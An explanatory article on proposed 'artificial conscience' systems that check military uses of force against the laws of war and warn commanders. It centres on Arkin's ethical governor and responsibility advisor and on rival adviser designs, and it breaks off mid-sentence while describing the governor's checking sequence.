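# Artificial conscience for military commanders: machines that warn of the ethical consequences of a decision

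## What an artificial conscience for commanders is

An artificial conscience for military commanders is a computer system that checks an intended use of force against the laws of war, warns the commander of the ethical and legal consequences, and records who accepts responsibility for going ahead. The commander still decides whether to use force. Engineers and philosophers have proposed such systems since 2007. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, produced the fullest design, as part of a plan for governing armed robots that includes a component for their human commanders.

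In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) recommended a "two-trigger" procedure for operators who are about to break a rule. Suppose an operator who controls an armed drone directly tries to shoot at enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. The first pull of the trigger does not fire the weapon but brings up a warning that the target is close to cultural property, which the laws of war protect. If no order requires an attack on this target, the warning includes that too. The operator can then desist, or pull the trigger again and so take responsibility for the shot. The cemetery comes from one of the paper's test scenarios, in which the software gave its warning earlier, while the operator was still preparing the mission.

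### Filter, monitor and adviser

The work belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to make machines reason or act by ethical standards. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, describe the field as concerned with whether machines behave acceptably toward their human users, and perhaps toward other machines. In a later book with the same title, they distinguish this from ethics for people who use machines, where the human is responsible for proper use. An adviser to a commander involves both, because the machine applies the standard while a human performs the act. The philosopher James Moor, in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, was willing to include a computer that serves as an ethical adviser in the field.

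Writers on military robots have described three different machines as an artificial conscience or something close to it. Arkin used the phrase mainly for a filter on a robot's own actions. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, the final report to the US Army Research Office (Arkin, 2009), described a "conscience" that limits what an autonomous robot may do. The filter sits between the robot's choice of action and its weapon, and can work with no human present.

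A monitor watches people instead. Arkin suggested in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots working in teams with soldiers could observe how all parties behave on the battlefield and report infractions, and that their presence alone might reduce infractions.

An adviser informs a human who is about to decide. One of the project's aims, according to the same 2009 report to the Army, was to warn military decision-makers in the field about the possible ethical consequences of tactical actions. Arkin meant only actions that involve autonomous weapons. He and his colleagues thought their adviser might also suit remotely controlled robots but did not pursue the idea. An adviser that assesses any use of force, whether by robots, artillery or infantry, extends their design.

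In *An Ethically Assisted Future*, a paper for the Naval War College, US Navy commander Aaron Robinson proposes an adviser with a much wider scope, an "Ethical Assistant" for strategists. It would compare a proposed course of action with the nation's professed values before operations begin, and warn if the mission later drifted from its purpose. Robinson illustrates the need with a fictional story set in 2031. The captain of an American destroyer mistakes a swarm of fishing boats for an attack and switches on the ship's automated defences, which sink 37 boats and kill 753 people, while the admirals are watching a Chinese fleet a thousand miles away. Arkin's rules come from written treaties and orders, but a nation's values are harder to state, and people in the same headquarters may disagree about them. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study by researchers at the US Air Force Academy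 and other institutions, has tested AI advisers with people making ethical military decisions.

The same rule-checking software could serve all three purposes, depending on whether its result goes to the weapon's controls, a superior officer, or the person about to fire. A working filter can stop an unlawful attack without anyone's agreement, but an adviser has an effect only if someone heeds it. An adviser is a decision-support system, software that gives information or recommendations to a human who decides, and it has the known problems of such systems. Users may accept its output without enough scrutiny (automation bias) or lose their capacity for moral judgement through lack of practice (moral deskilling). When a machine has shaped a decision, there may also be no human who can fairly be held responsible for any resulting harm, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

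"Conscience" overstates what any of these machines has. Moor hoped that robots would one day act *from* ethical principles, but a rule-checker merely acts according to them. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) makes the related objection that ethical conduct in war does not reduce to technical compliance, and that responsible command depends on keeping obedience to rules separate from judgement. This objection applies most strongly to the filter, which leaves no room for judgement once someone has loaded the rules. It applies much less to an adviser, because judgement stays with the commander. Even so, a commander may treat the absence of a warning as moral clearance, when it means only that the software found no listed rule against the decision.

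### The law an adviser applies

The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are the international rules on conduct in armed conflict, many of them set out in treaties such as the Geneva Conventions. An imaginary case can introduce the main rules. A patrol reports an enemy lorry full of ammunition parked in a village street, and a commander considers an airstrike.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian property, and to aim only at military targets. The lorry and its armed crew are military targets, but the villagers and their houses are not.

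Military necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires. Burning the village's grain in revenge serves no such purpose, unlike destroying the ammunition.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. A commander may not, for example, flatten an occupied school to destroy one lorry. The rule rests on an old moral theory, the principle of double effect. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that, under this principle, an attacker may be excused for civilian deaths that were foreseen if they were not intended and the attack was proportionate. The philosopher Michael Walzer thought this too lenient. His principle of double intention adds that the attacker must deliberately try to reduce the deaths, and Arkin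 adopted that stricter version.

The legal counterpart of Walzer's demand is the duty to take precautions, which requires attackers to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. The commander might wait until the lorry reaches open road, or choose a smaller weapon. According to Human Rights Watch's *Airstrikes*, none of the airstrikes that US and NATO forces planned in advance in Afghanistan in 2008 appeared to have caused civilian casualties, and only one did in 2007. The main factor in whether civilians died seemed to be whether a strike was planned or was a rapid response to events on the ground. Planned strikes may also have had easier targets, but the comparison suggests that an adviser can help most during planning, and that commanders have the least time to read a warning in the hurried strikes that most endanger civilians.

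Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force in a given mission. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids. The cemetery scenario is based on an event in July 2006, when US forces in Afghanistan watched a large group of Taliban fighters, considered an attack and held their fire. According to CBS News, the military said the group was on the grounds of a cemetery and was probably holding a funeral. NBC News had claimed that Army officers wanted to use missiles from a Predator drone but that rules of engagement barring attacks on cemeteries prevented them. When Arkin and colleagues rebuilt the event in software, they derived the prohibition from the laws of war instead. A designer has to attribute each prohibition correctly, because headquarters can change its rules of engagement for the next mission but not the law,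 and a commander who reads a warning needs to know which of the two is at stake.

Finally, soldiers must obey lawful orders but refuse unlawful ones. A commander who receives an unlawful order must neither carry it out nor pass it down. Arkin and colleagues give an example from Apache helicopter video footage. The crew fires on three insurgents who are laying a bomb, killing two and wounding the third, and the pilot is then told to kill the wounded man. The first attack had a lawful target, but the instruction was probably unlawful, because a fighter put out of action by wounds is no longer a lawful target.

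According to the same paper, American military doctrine lets an accused soldier plead superior orders as a defence, unless the soldier knew that the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known it. An adviser affects this defence because a soldier who has read and dismissed a warning naming the rule the order breaks will find it hard to plead ignorance later.

Arkin's system reduces this body of law and orders to two kinds of rule. A prohibition forbids a lethal action and may come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. An obligation requires a lethal action and comes only from the rules of engagement. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does.

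### Arkin's project

In an interview with Robohub, Arkin traced the work to the first international symposium on roboethics, in 2004. Two years later, Arkin proposed a project to the US Army Research Office and won a three-year grant of $300,000. According to *Ethical Robots*, a Communications of the ACM article based on an interview with Arkin, the project was "a hard sell" and the grant was far smaller than any Arkin had previously received from the Defense Department. The plan was to spend a year each on surveying opinion, designing the system, and building a working prototype.

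The survey, which closed in October 2007, asked roboticists, policymakers, soldiers and members of the public about lethal robots. Of the respondents, 56% opposed letting an autonomous robot take human life. Arkin described the typical respondent as a young, educated Western man with a positive attitude toward robots. The sample therefore cannot represent the general public, but any bias probably favored robots.

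The design appeared the same year in a 117-page technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, reproduced part of its summary, in which Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* followed in May 2009. The publisher's page describes an "artificial conscience" for robots that could potentially behave more ethically in battle than humans do. That potential was Arkin's main reason for the project. On the same page, the roboticist Noel Sharkey recommends the book but disagrees with Arkin about the value of giving a robot an artificial conscience.

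The architecture has four parts, which come into play at different moments:

- The responsibility advisor informs operators and commanders of their obligations before a mission and obtains their explicit acceptance of responsibility, and it does so again when they want an override, meaning a human decision that reverses what the system has permitted or refused.
- Ethical behavioural control builds the limits into the robot's behaviours from the start, so that the robot's controller proposes only acceptable actions.
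- The ethical governor checks each lethal action that the controller does propose and blocks those that break the rules.
- The ethical adaptor changes the robot's later behaviour after something has gone wrong, using a mathematical model of guilt that, in Arkin, *Moral Emotions for Robots*, responds to unexpectedly high battle damage.

Only the responsibility advisor is an adviser in the sense defined above, but it depends on the governor, whose rules supply the content of its warnings.

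The governor is named after a part of the steam engine. James Watt's governor consisted of weights on a spindle that the engine turned. When the engine ran too fast, the weights swung outward and a linkage narrowed the steam valve; when it slowed, they dropped and the valve opened again. Arkin and colleagues liken the robot's controller to the engine. The controller produces behaviour, and the governor, added between the controller and the robot's moving parts, keeps that behaviour within set ethical bounds.

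*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* criticises the comparison on two grounds. The first is that Watt's device uses feedback to correct deviations from a reference speed, whereas moral behaviour does not consist in correcting deviations from a reference action. This is a fair objection to the metaphor but a weaker one to the machine, since Arkin's governor blocks an action before it happens and so resembles a safety catch more than a speed regulator. The second is a conflict of interest. A mill owner wants the engine to run steadily and has no motive to defeat the governor, but an army wants to win, and the people who design and operate its robots may gain by loosening the ethical limits. The paper concludes that effective control in the form Arkin proposed is impossible. That seems too strong, given that armies do sometimes restrain themselves to their own disadvantage, as US forces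 did at the cemetery. But the conflict is real, and it is sharper for an adviser than for a filter, because the person whom the warning inconveniences also decides whether to heed it.

Arkin's team built and ran its prototypes in MissionLab, the laboratory's own software for planning robot missions and carrying them out with simulated or real robots. The governor controlled a simulated drone. The responsibility advisor was only partly finished. In its feasibility test, an experimenter played a naive user on two missions, the cemetery and the Apache attack, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions in both. No commander took part, so the test is evidence only that the program could retrieve and present its rules.

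It is unclear what the Defense Department did with the results. "You just finish the project, hand it in, and get little or no feedback," Arkin told Communications of the ACM, adding that officials kept in touch, which might mean they were interested in more research. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, a later essay sympathetic to the project, treats some of the architecture as dated. Arkin had always intended the components for civilian robots as well, and his group's best-documented later work is in that field. Winfield, Michael, Pitt and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Ethics*, knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots. The one from Arkin's group was a robot that mediates in healthcare.

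## Why build an adviser, and how much authority to give it

Arkin hopes that robots would behave better in battle than people do, though not perfectly. This is an argument for robots that fire weapons. It needs some reworking before it supports a machine that only advises, because an adviser leaves the decision to a person, who still has the failings that the robot was meant to avoid.

### The evidence of human failure

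The main evidence is a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq anonymously. Arkin reproduces its findings on ethics. About 10% of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants, either by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. Well over a third would allow torture, whether to save a comrade or to obtain important information, and 17% agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Just under 10% reported that their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish its mission. On other questions the answers of soldiers and Marines differed:

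| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Did not agree that their sergeants and officers had made it clear not to mistreat noncombatants | over a quarter | a third |
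| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite ethics training | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants, and violations were more common among those who had lost a team member. Arkin concluded from these figures and from histories of earlier wars that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to follow the laws of war amid the horror of battle, even when trained.

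The survey supports a weaker claim. Most of its questions concern attitudes, and the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* quotes an official who said that the troops with such thoughts had not acted on them or mistreated anyone. That cannot be quite right, since one in ten admitted to mistreatment. But more than three times as many troops accepted torture as admitted to any mistreatment, even though the admissions include damage to property. Troops may understate their own misconduct, even anonymously. The findings also give no rate for unlawful killing, the harm an adviser most needs to prevent. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam in which every man in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. The study counted witnesses together with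 perpetrators, so one massacre could add a whole company to the total.

The words "even when they have had training" are the most doubtful part of the conclusion. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed a programme in which leaders of an infantry brigade in Iraq discussed ethical dilemmas with their own soldiers. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the training used clips from popular films and lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and 421 randomly selected soldiers took part in the assessment. Reports of misconduct fell, soldiers became more willing to report comrades, and 97% said the training made clear how to respond to noncombatants. The frequency and intensity of combat were the best predictors of unethical behaviour. Post-traumatic stress disorder did not predict it once Warner and colleagues allowed for combat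 experience.

The soldiers reported these results themselves, soon after hearing what the right answers were, so the true effect may be smaller. Still, an hour of discussion with a sergeant costs very little, and anyone who proposes an expensive machine should compare it with that. The best argument for a machine is that it could be present when the commander decides, while the training takes place in a classroom.

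### From a robot that fires to a machine that advises

Arkin gives six reasons why a robot might behave better than a soldier, and they transfer unevenly to an adviser.

A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed the target, when a frightened soldier might shoot first. A commander can also sacrifice it if necessary. This advantage mostly disappears when the machine only advises, because the soldiers at the roadblock still risk their lives by waiting. The ship's captain in Robinson's story, who mistook fishing boats for an attack, would still have feared for the crew even with an adviser. An adviser could at most supply evidence about the danger, for example that its sensors have detected no incoming fire.

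Commanders far from the fighting have a different problem, which Arkin calls "numbed killing". Operators in Nevada drop bombs on Afghanistan, and the distance lets them avoid thinking about the people they kill. A warning that spells out who is likely to die addresses this directly. On this point, the case for an adviser is stronger at a distant headquarters than in a patrol under fire.

Designers can also leave anger out of a robot, but an adviser serves a human commander who may still be angry. The explanations for war crimes that Arkin collects include revenge after heavy losses, ignorance of the laws of war, unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to identify, pressure for a high body count, and pleasure in the power to kill. An adviser might help with ignorance and unclear orders, but it can do little about a headquarters that demands a high body count or a soldier who enjoys killing. The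 survey finding that best supports an adviser is therefore one of the less shocking ones, that nearly a third of troops had faced situations in which they did not know what to do.

Better sensors and faster processing are as useful in an adviser as in an autonomous robot, since the information a robot would have used to decide can go to a human instead. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, take an example from Haditha in Iraq, where US Marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in November 2005 after a roadside bomb killed one of their own. In their emotional state, the Marines failed to notice that a civilian car was riding too high to be full of explosives. A machine that scanned the scene could have pointed this out.

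The remaining claim about judgement concerns "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin cites the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, and suggests that a robot need not make this kind of error. French and Lindsay draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same event. In their account, the ship's Aegis radar system identified the airliner as a fighter, and none of the eighteen people in the command crew disagreed with the computer, although the plane was broadcasting civilian signals. If the crew was fitting evidence to a belief, another source of information might have helped. But if the crew was deferring to a machine, a second machine might have made things worse. On either account, an adviser that displays the evidence against the current identification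 would be better than one that adds its own identification.

Arkin offers no test of whether a machine that monitors soldiers would deter anyone, though the idea looks attractive given the survey, in which so many troops would not report a comrade. A report also achieves nothing unless a superior acts on it, and Arkin's own sources give reason to doubt that one would. Combat commanders in Vietnam regarded the laws of war as unnecessary and unrealistic. A lawyer who defended a general's decision not to prosecute suspected war crimes compared those laws to the Ten Commandments, which exist but nobody heeds. A commander who expects the machine to report the unit also has a reason to leave it switched off, and may then go without its advice.

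Replacing soldiers with robots would remove the human reluctance to kill, which an adviser would leave in place. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War. Only 15% had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, although 80% had the opportunity. Arkin takes this as a sign of how hard it is to make people fight. This reluctance is also a safeguard, since someone who hesitates to shoot an enemy will probably hesitate to shoot a villager.

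A robot that fires has to do better than the soldier it replaces, while an adviser has to help commanders do better than they would alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 proposed attacks would be unlawful. The adviser warns about 8 of them and the commander heeds half of the warnings, which prevents 4 unlawful attacks. If the adviser also warns by mistake about 10 of the 90 lawful attacks, the commander needlessly calls off 5 of those. And if the commander checks less carefully when no warning appears, 4 new mistakes would cancel the whole gain. An adviser can therefore be useful even if it misses many violations, but accuracy alone does not make it useful.

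*The Ethical Upside to Artificial Intelligence* (Reeves, 2020) makes a case that suits an adviser better than Arkin's does. Reeves, a US Air Force captain with several combat deployments, argues that poor food, fatigue and stress make a leader's judgement inconsistent, whereas software that applies the leader's own ethical standards does not tire. To train the software, leaders would have to label and score the choices in sample dilemmas, which would also force them to state those standards. But the advice matters most when the leader's judgement is impaired, which is also when the leader is least able to notice that the advice is wrong. Reeves would go beyond advice and let a weapon that has lost contact with its operator divert or disarm itself when civilians appear near the target. That is a filter, and the argument about self-protection applies to it in full because the missile can destroy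 itself at no risk to anyone's life.

### Tool, coach or enforcer

The designer of an adviser must decide how much authority to give it. Probasco and Jang (2025), in *Military AI*, use the massacre at My Lai to examine this question. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley attacked the Vietnamese village, where they expected a Viet Cong unit but found mostly old men, women and children. The soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people. Hugh Thompson, an Army helicopter pilot, saw the killing from the air, landed several times to help the villagers, and confronted Calley. On a future battlefield, the aircraft overhead may well be a drone, and Probasco and Jang ask what a "Thompson drone" should be able to do.

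If the drone only films the village or relays radio messages, it is a tool, with a narrow task and a goal set by people. If it tells Calley that the people in front of him are civilians and recommends that the unit stop firing while it reassesses, the drone is weighing the operation's goal of destroying the enemy against its goal of protecting noncombatants, and recommending which should take priority. Probasco and Jang call a machine with this much discretion over goals a coach. In their comparison, an alarm clock that rings is a tool, even though it interferes with the sleeper's wishes, but one that recommended a new job with a later start would be a coach.

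Whether the machine is a coach or an enforcer depends on how free the human is to ignore it. Calley could have ignored a message from the drone. He would have been less free to do so if the drone had recorded his refusal and reported it to a higher headquarters. Probasco and Jang compare this intermediate case to a sports coach who can take a player off the field. A drone that threatened to shoot would be an enforcer, because the soldiers could no longer safely ignore it. The real Thompson did something similar when he told his crew to fire on the American soldiers if they fired on the villagers or on him.

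A machine's discretion is separate from its force, though the sequence from tool to coach to enforcer tends to hide this. Arkin's ethical governor has very little discretion, yet it blocks a shot unless someone overrides it, so it is an enforcer with the narrow remit of a tool. A designer could reasonably give a machine more force where it needs little discretion because the rule is narrow and clear, as with a marked hospital, and less force where it must weigh one goal against another.

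My Lai is a hard case for any machine that only advises, because Calley already had the information he needed. Thompson told him that the people appeared to be civilians and that nobody had fired on the Americans, and Calley told Thompson to mind his own business. Probasco and Jang accept that coaching may not prevent such a massacre, and that a commander might shoot down the drone to get rid of it. A message to every soldier in the company might have reached someone more willing to listen. A report to headquarters would have relied on the Army to act, and the Army later tried to cover up the killings.

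Calley's massacre of unarmed villagers, where enforcement seems the obvious answer, is also the kind of situation a machine could most easily judge correctly. In a confused firefight, the same drone might threaten soldiers who were lawfully defending themselves. Whoever wrote the drone's rules would also control its power, and a government could program it to punish soldiers for refusing an unlawful order. Probasco and Jang see signs that senior leaders in Russia and China might turn to technical systems because they do not trust the training or judgement of lower ranks. Probasco and Jang want military leaders to consider how each choice affects the independent judgement of the people under them, and do not recommend giving machines more authority.

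Even a coach that nobody has to obey may reduce that independence. Probasco and Jang ask whether people would hesitate more to dismiss a human-sounding voice than a line of text, and whether they would defer more to an "expert advisor" than to an identical system labelled a "support tool". They leave these questions open, so the software's voice or label might give it more or less authority than its designers intended.

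### What the human receives

Four published designs leave the decision with a human but put different things in front of that person. French and Lindsay propose an option generator. Robinson's Ethical Assistant compares plans with a nation's values. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, describe an adviser modelled on an imaginary perfect judge. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, want a machine that mainly questions its user. These last two pairs are philosophers who write about everyday moral choices, so a military version is an extrapolation. The lorry full of ammunition in a village street, from the earlier discussion of the law, can illustrate how the outputs would differ:

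| Design | What the commander might see | Standard behind the output |
|---|---|---|
| Option generator | Strike now, wait for open road, or use a smaller weapon, with the advantages and costs of each | Law, rules of engagement and mission goals, which the human interprets |
| Ethical Assistant | A flag that strikes in villages conflict with the campaign's declared aim of protecting the population | The nation's professed values |
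| Ideal-observer adviser | A ranking of the same choices, with the best one marked | The commander's own principles, within fixed limits |
| Socratic assistant | "How do you know that the houses are empty?" | Facts, logic and clarity, with no fixed moral theory |

French and Lindsay propose the option generator as a reply to Arkin. They agree with him that rage, fear and tunnel vision lead soldiers into terrible decisions, but they want a machine to widen the soldier's view, not take over. It would state facts neutrally, remind troops of the rules of engagement and, where time allows, set out the pros and cons of several choices. It must never offer only one course of action, because people trust computers too readily and would treat a single option as an order. French and Lindsay are encouraged by Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which a rebellious peer or a second authority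 could get people to stop obeying the first authority simply by asking questions. But Milgram's dissenters were people, and a calm message on a screen may not have the same effect.

Because this design lists options instead of clearly refusing, it is badly suited to a case like that of the wounded insurgent in the Apache footage. If the machine lists the shot, it presents a crime as one choice among several, and if it leaves the shot out, it has in effect prohibited it. French and Lindsay leave the interpretation of the law to humans, partly so that a commander can still reject an act that is legal but wrong. Yet in one of their sample messages, the system reports that the current rules prohibit firing unless fired upon and that it has detected no incoming rounds, which leaves little to interpret. That message seems right for a soldier with seconds to decide, while the longer list suits a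 headquarters with an hour.

The ideal observer is an imagined being whose reactions the philosopher Roderick Firth used to explain moral statements. It knows every non-moral fact, holds all of them in mind at once, has no personal interest or passion, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. Giubilini and Savulescu want software that comes closer to this than people can. A large difference is that the user supplies the moral principles. For example, the software would tell a user who cares about animals which nearby restaurant best fits that concern. Its advice always has the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", and it can rank the alternatives by how well they comply. A panel of moral experts would set basic filters to prevent its use for plainly immoral ends.

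Those filters rule out the commander's central question. Giubilini and Savulescu write that users should know the adviser "cannot advise about how and when to kill", though they think a later version might recognise exceptions, such as killing someone who is about to blow up a building. Extending the design to war raises another problem, because the adviser starts from the user's principles. It would give more permissive advice to a commander who cares little about enemy civilians than to one who cares a great deal, although the laws of war bind both equally. Reeves's software would have the same problem, since it would help leaders make the right choice "however they define that". A military version would therefore have to rely mostly on the fixed filters, which would make it similar to Arkin's rule-checker.

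Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, add that a manufacturer could build a moral adviser to nudge people towards the company's own interests. They suggest that such advisers be certified and give a detailed justification with every recommendation. Armies need both safeguards at least as much, since an army that commissions its own adviser may prefer a lenient one. The civilian idea has moved towards working software. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) combines several language models to build an adviser of this general kind.

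Lara and Deckers object both to machines that decide for people and to machines that recommend. They raise five problems with machines that decide: people disagree about which moral theory to program; designers and hardware make errors; a computer lacks the emotional sensitivity that moral judgement requires; a fixed program would stop morality from developing; and people who merely obey no longer act morally. Lara and Deckers acknowledge that the third claim is contested, but the others do not depend on it. They object to machines that recommend, including the one Giubilini and Savulescu propose, because the user chooses some values and then only accepts or rejects the results. Such a user need not understand how the values lead to the advice, and would be little wiser if the machine broke down.

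In Lara and Deckers' Socratic alternative, the user proposes a solution, the machine tests the user's reasoning, and the user makes the final decision. They list six functions for the machine: to check factual claims, clarify concepts, expose faulty logic, compare the judgement with positions in ethics, warn of personal limitations such as lack of sleep, and advise on how to carry out the decision. Most of these would be useful to a military staff. A warning about lack of sleep, for instance, addresses the worry about tired leaders without telling them what to do.

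A Socratic assistant needs time for dialogue, which a hurried airstrike does not allow. Lara and Deckers also want the machine to avoid bias towards particular values or theories, but an army cannot treat the protection of prisoners as an open question. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI would do better than human teaching at improving people morally only if it aimed to strengthen their capacity to decide for themselves, rather than to influence their behaviour directly. That aim may be right for moral education, and it addresses the danger of moral deskilling, but the villagers beside the lorry need the unlawful attack prevented whether or not the commander learns anything. The Socratic assistant therefore suits staff colleges and the early stages of planning, while commanders need a plain warning in the last minutes before a strike.

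*Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) reports the more general criticism that artificial moral advisers assume stable and universal principles, although people's values change with experience and culture. This criticism applies far more to Robinson's Ethical Assistant than to an adviser that works from written law.

Robinson divides the Assistant's software into one part that predicts a range of outcomes, including the likely responses of adversaries, allies and neutral parties, and another that tests those outcomes against the stated objectives and values. The strategist sees where the outcomes are most likely to conflict with those objectives and values, and may also see alternative plans, but the Assistant must have no power to direct actions. Robinson recommends two or three Assistants of different design within a large organisation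 such as the Defense Department, because disagreements between them could expose a bias that would go unnoticed with only one. Testing a plan against both objectives and values is valuable because a plan can obey every rule and still defeat its own purpose. But a commander who dislikes a warning can always reply that the designers got the nation's values wrong, and there is no definitive text of those values to check.

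### Advice on whether to go to war

Robinson would also use the Assistant to help decide whether to fight at all, a decision made before any commander chooses a target. Arkin set this question aside and dealt mainly with conduct during war. A small group of political leaders usually makes the decision, and senior commanders tell them what force could achieve and what losses it would bring. The leaders often have days or weeks to decide, so the Assistant could present far more than a one-line warning.

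The worked example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States argued that Iraq's concealment of its weapons programmes violated international principles and that al-Qaeda might obtain the weapons. According to Robinson, an Assistant that valued international law would have compared this with earlier cases and flagged an inconsistency, because the United States and the United Nations had not intervened when Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. It would have concluded that the real motives were the risk to the West and the stability of the oil-based economic order. Robinson believes this would have made the debate more honest, though it would not necessarily have stopped the war. The Assistant could also have warned that excluding all members of the ruling Baath party from the new government presumed guilt and would drive people to desperate measures to support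 their families.

The example works better as an illustration than as evidence. Robinson concedes that the critical decisions are apparent in hindsight, and an Assistant in 2003 would have worked from the same faulty intelligence about Iraq's weapons as everyone else. Many prominent people gave warnings at the time, and others dismissed them as party politics. Robinson expects an Assistant to avoid this because it has no agenda of its own, but people choose its values and data, and opponents of its conclusions would surely point this out. Robinson also suggests competitions in which developers' systems explain historical decisions. But wars are few and their outcomes are known, so a system could fit all of them and still be wrong about the next.

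A leader could also enter false values to obtain a favourable assessment. Robinson answers that the inputs are transparent, so leaders become accountable for the values they declare, even insincere ones. This works only if someone outside the leader's circle can read the inputs, and governments normally keep war plans secret. An enforcer is hardly an option at this level, because it would take the decision for war away from elected politicians. Such an adviser's influence would depend mostly on who else was allowed to see its warnings, such as a legislature that has to approve the war or an ally whose troops would join it.

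## Writing the laws of war and orders as rules a machine can check

The laws of war and a mission's orders are already written down, unlike a nation's professed values. Arkin argues that battlefield ethics is easier to build into a machine than the ethics of ordinary life, and told Robohub that the logic need not go deep because the rules are so explicit in many cases. But Arkin has also listed converting treaties into a form machines can use among the "daunting problems remaining". Both can be true, because a ban on attacking hospitals is easy to write down, but the circumstances in which a hospital loses its protection are much harder to put in machine-readable form.

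### The parts of a rule

Each rule in the ethical governor is a record with several fields. The table lists the fields Arkin and colleagues describe, with the entries for the rule that protects the cemetery in their test scenario.

| Field | Purpose | Entry in the cemetery rule |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation | Prohibition |
| Origin | Names the source of the rule | Laws of war |
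| Active | Switches the rule on or off for the current mission | Active |
| Brief description | Gives people a short label | Cultural Proximity Prohibition |
| Full description | Gives people the law or order behind the rule | A ban on attacking cultural property, such as religious buildings |
| Classification | Sorts the rules into classes, which fixes the order of checking | None in the published example |
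| Logical form | States the condition that the software tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" means that the system has identified the target with enough certainty. The governor decides from the logical form alone. The descriptions explain the result to a human, and an adviser would take the wording of its warnings from them.

A rule's description and its logical form can differ. In this example, the description forbids attacks on cultural property, while the logical form covers any target close to it. A commander who planned to hit a vehicle on the road outside a museum would read that the law forbids attacking museums, and could fairly object that the museum was not the target. A lawyer who read only the descriptions or a programmer who read only the logic would miss the mismatch, so someone has to compare the two for every rule.

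The governor keeps its rules in two databases. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions that apply across missions, mainly the laws of war. Short-term memory holds the prohibitions and obligations in the current mission's rules of engagement. Any change to long-term memory needs "two-key" permission. The published design does not describe the procedure, but the term normally means that two people must agree, which would prevent one officer from deleting a rule such as the protection of hospitals.

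This safeguard should protect two settings as well as the wording of the rules. One is the field that marks each rule as active or inactive, which also records operators' overrides. The other is the level of certainty the system requires, which someone sets before each mission. An army could weaken the governor by changing either setting, even with every prohibition still in place.

### Why permission is not enough

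People usually assume that whatever the rules do not forbid, they permit. Arkin sets a stricter condition for lethal force, which the mission's rules of engagement must positively require. Let F₁ to Fₙ stand for the conditions in the active prohibitions and O₁ to Oₘ for those in the active obligations. An attack passes the rules only if this expression is true:

(not F₁ and not F₂ … and not Fₙ) and (O₁ or O₂ … or Oₘ)

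The second half of Arkin's condition protects targets that the rule writers overlooked, because the robot cannot attack them unless an order also covers them. Without it, the robot could attack anything that no rule protected, so every gap in the list of prohibitions would expose someone to attack. The condition also ties each attack to a human decision, because the robot cannot open fire merely on finding that it lawfully could.

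How much protection this gives depends on how narrowly commanders write their orders. In the team's tests, one obligation was to engage enemy convoys. If the programmers had left out the rule protecting medical transports, that order would have covered a convoy of lorries carrying wounded soldiers. The word "obligation" is also too strong, since an obligation never compels the robot to fire. A prohibition or too much expected harm to civilians still stops the attack.

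Rules that cover only prohibitions and obligations suit a human commander less well than a robot, because they have no category for an act that is lawful but optional. Orders often allow an attack and leave the choice to the officer on the spot. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, give the example of child soldiers. Firing on them may be legal if they are openly hostile, because soldiers have a right to defend themselves, but a conscientious soldier would look for another option.

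This later work describes the laws of war as prohibitions, permissions and obligations, and an adviser needs all three. A commander deciding whether to shoot at a child would benefit from reading "Lawful, but no order requires it." If the adviser treated every missing obligation as a violation, it would flag many lawful attacks, and commanders would soon stop reading its warnings.

### The check, step by step

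The governor considers an attack only if the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility. When the robot's controller then proposes to fire, the check runs in this order:

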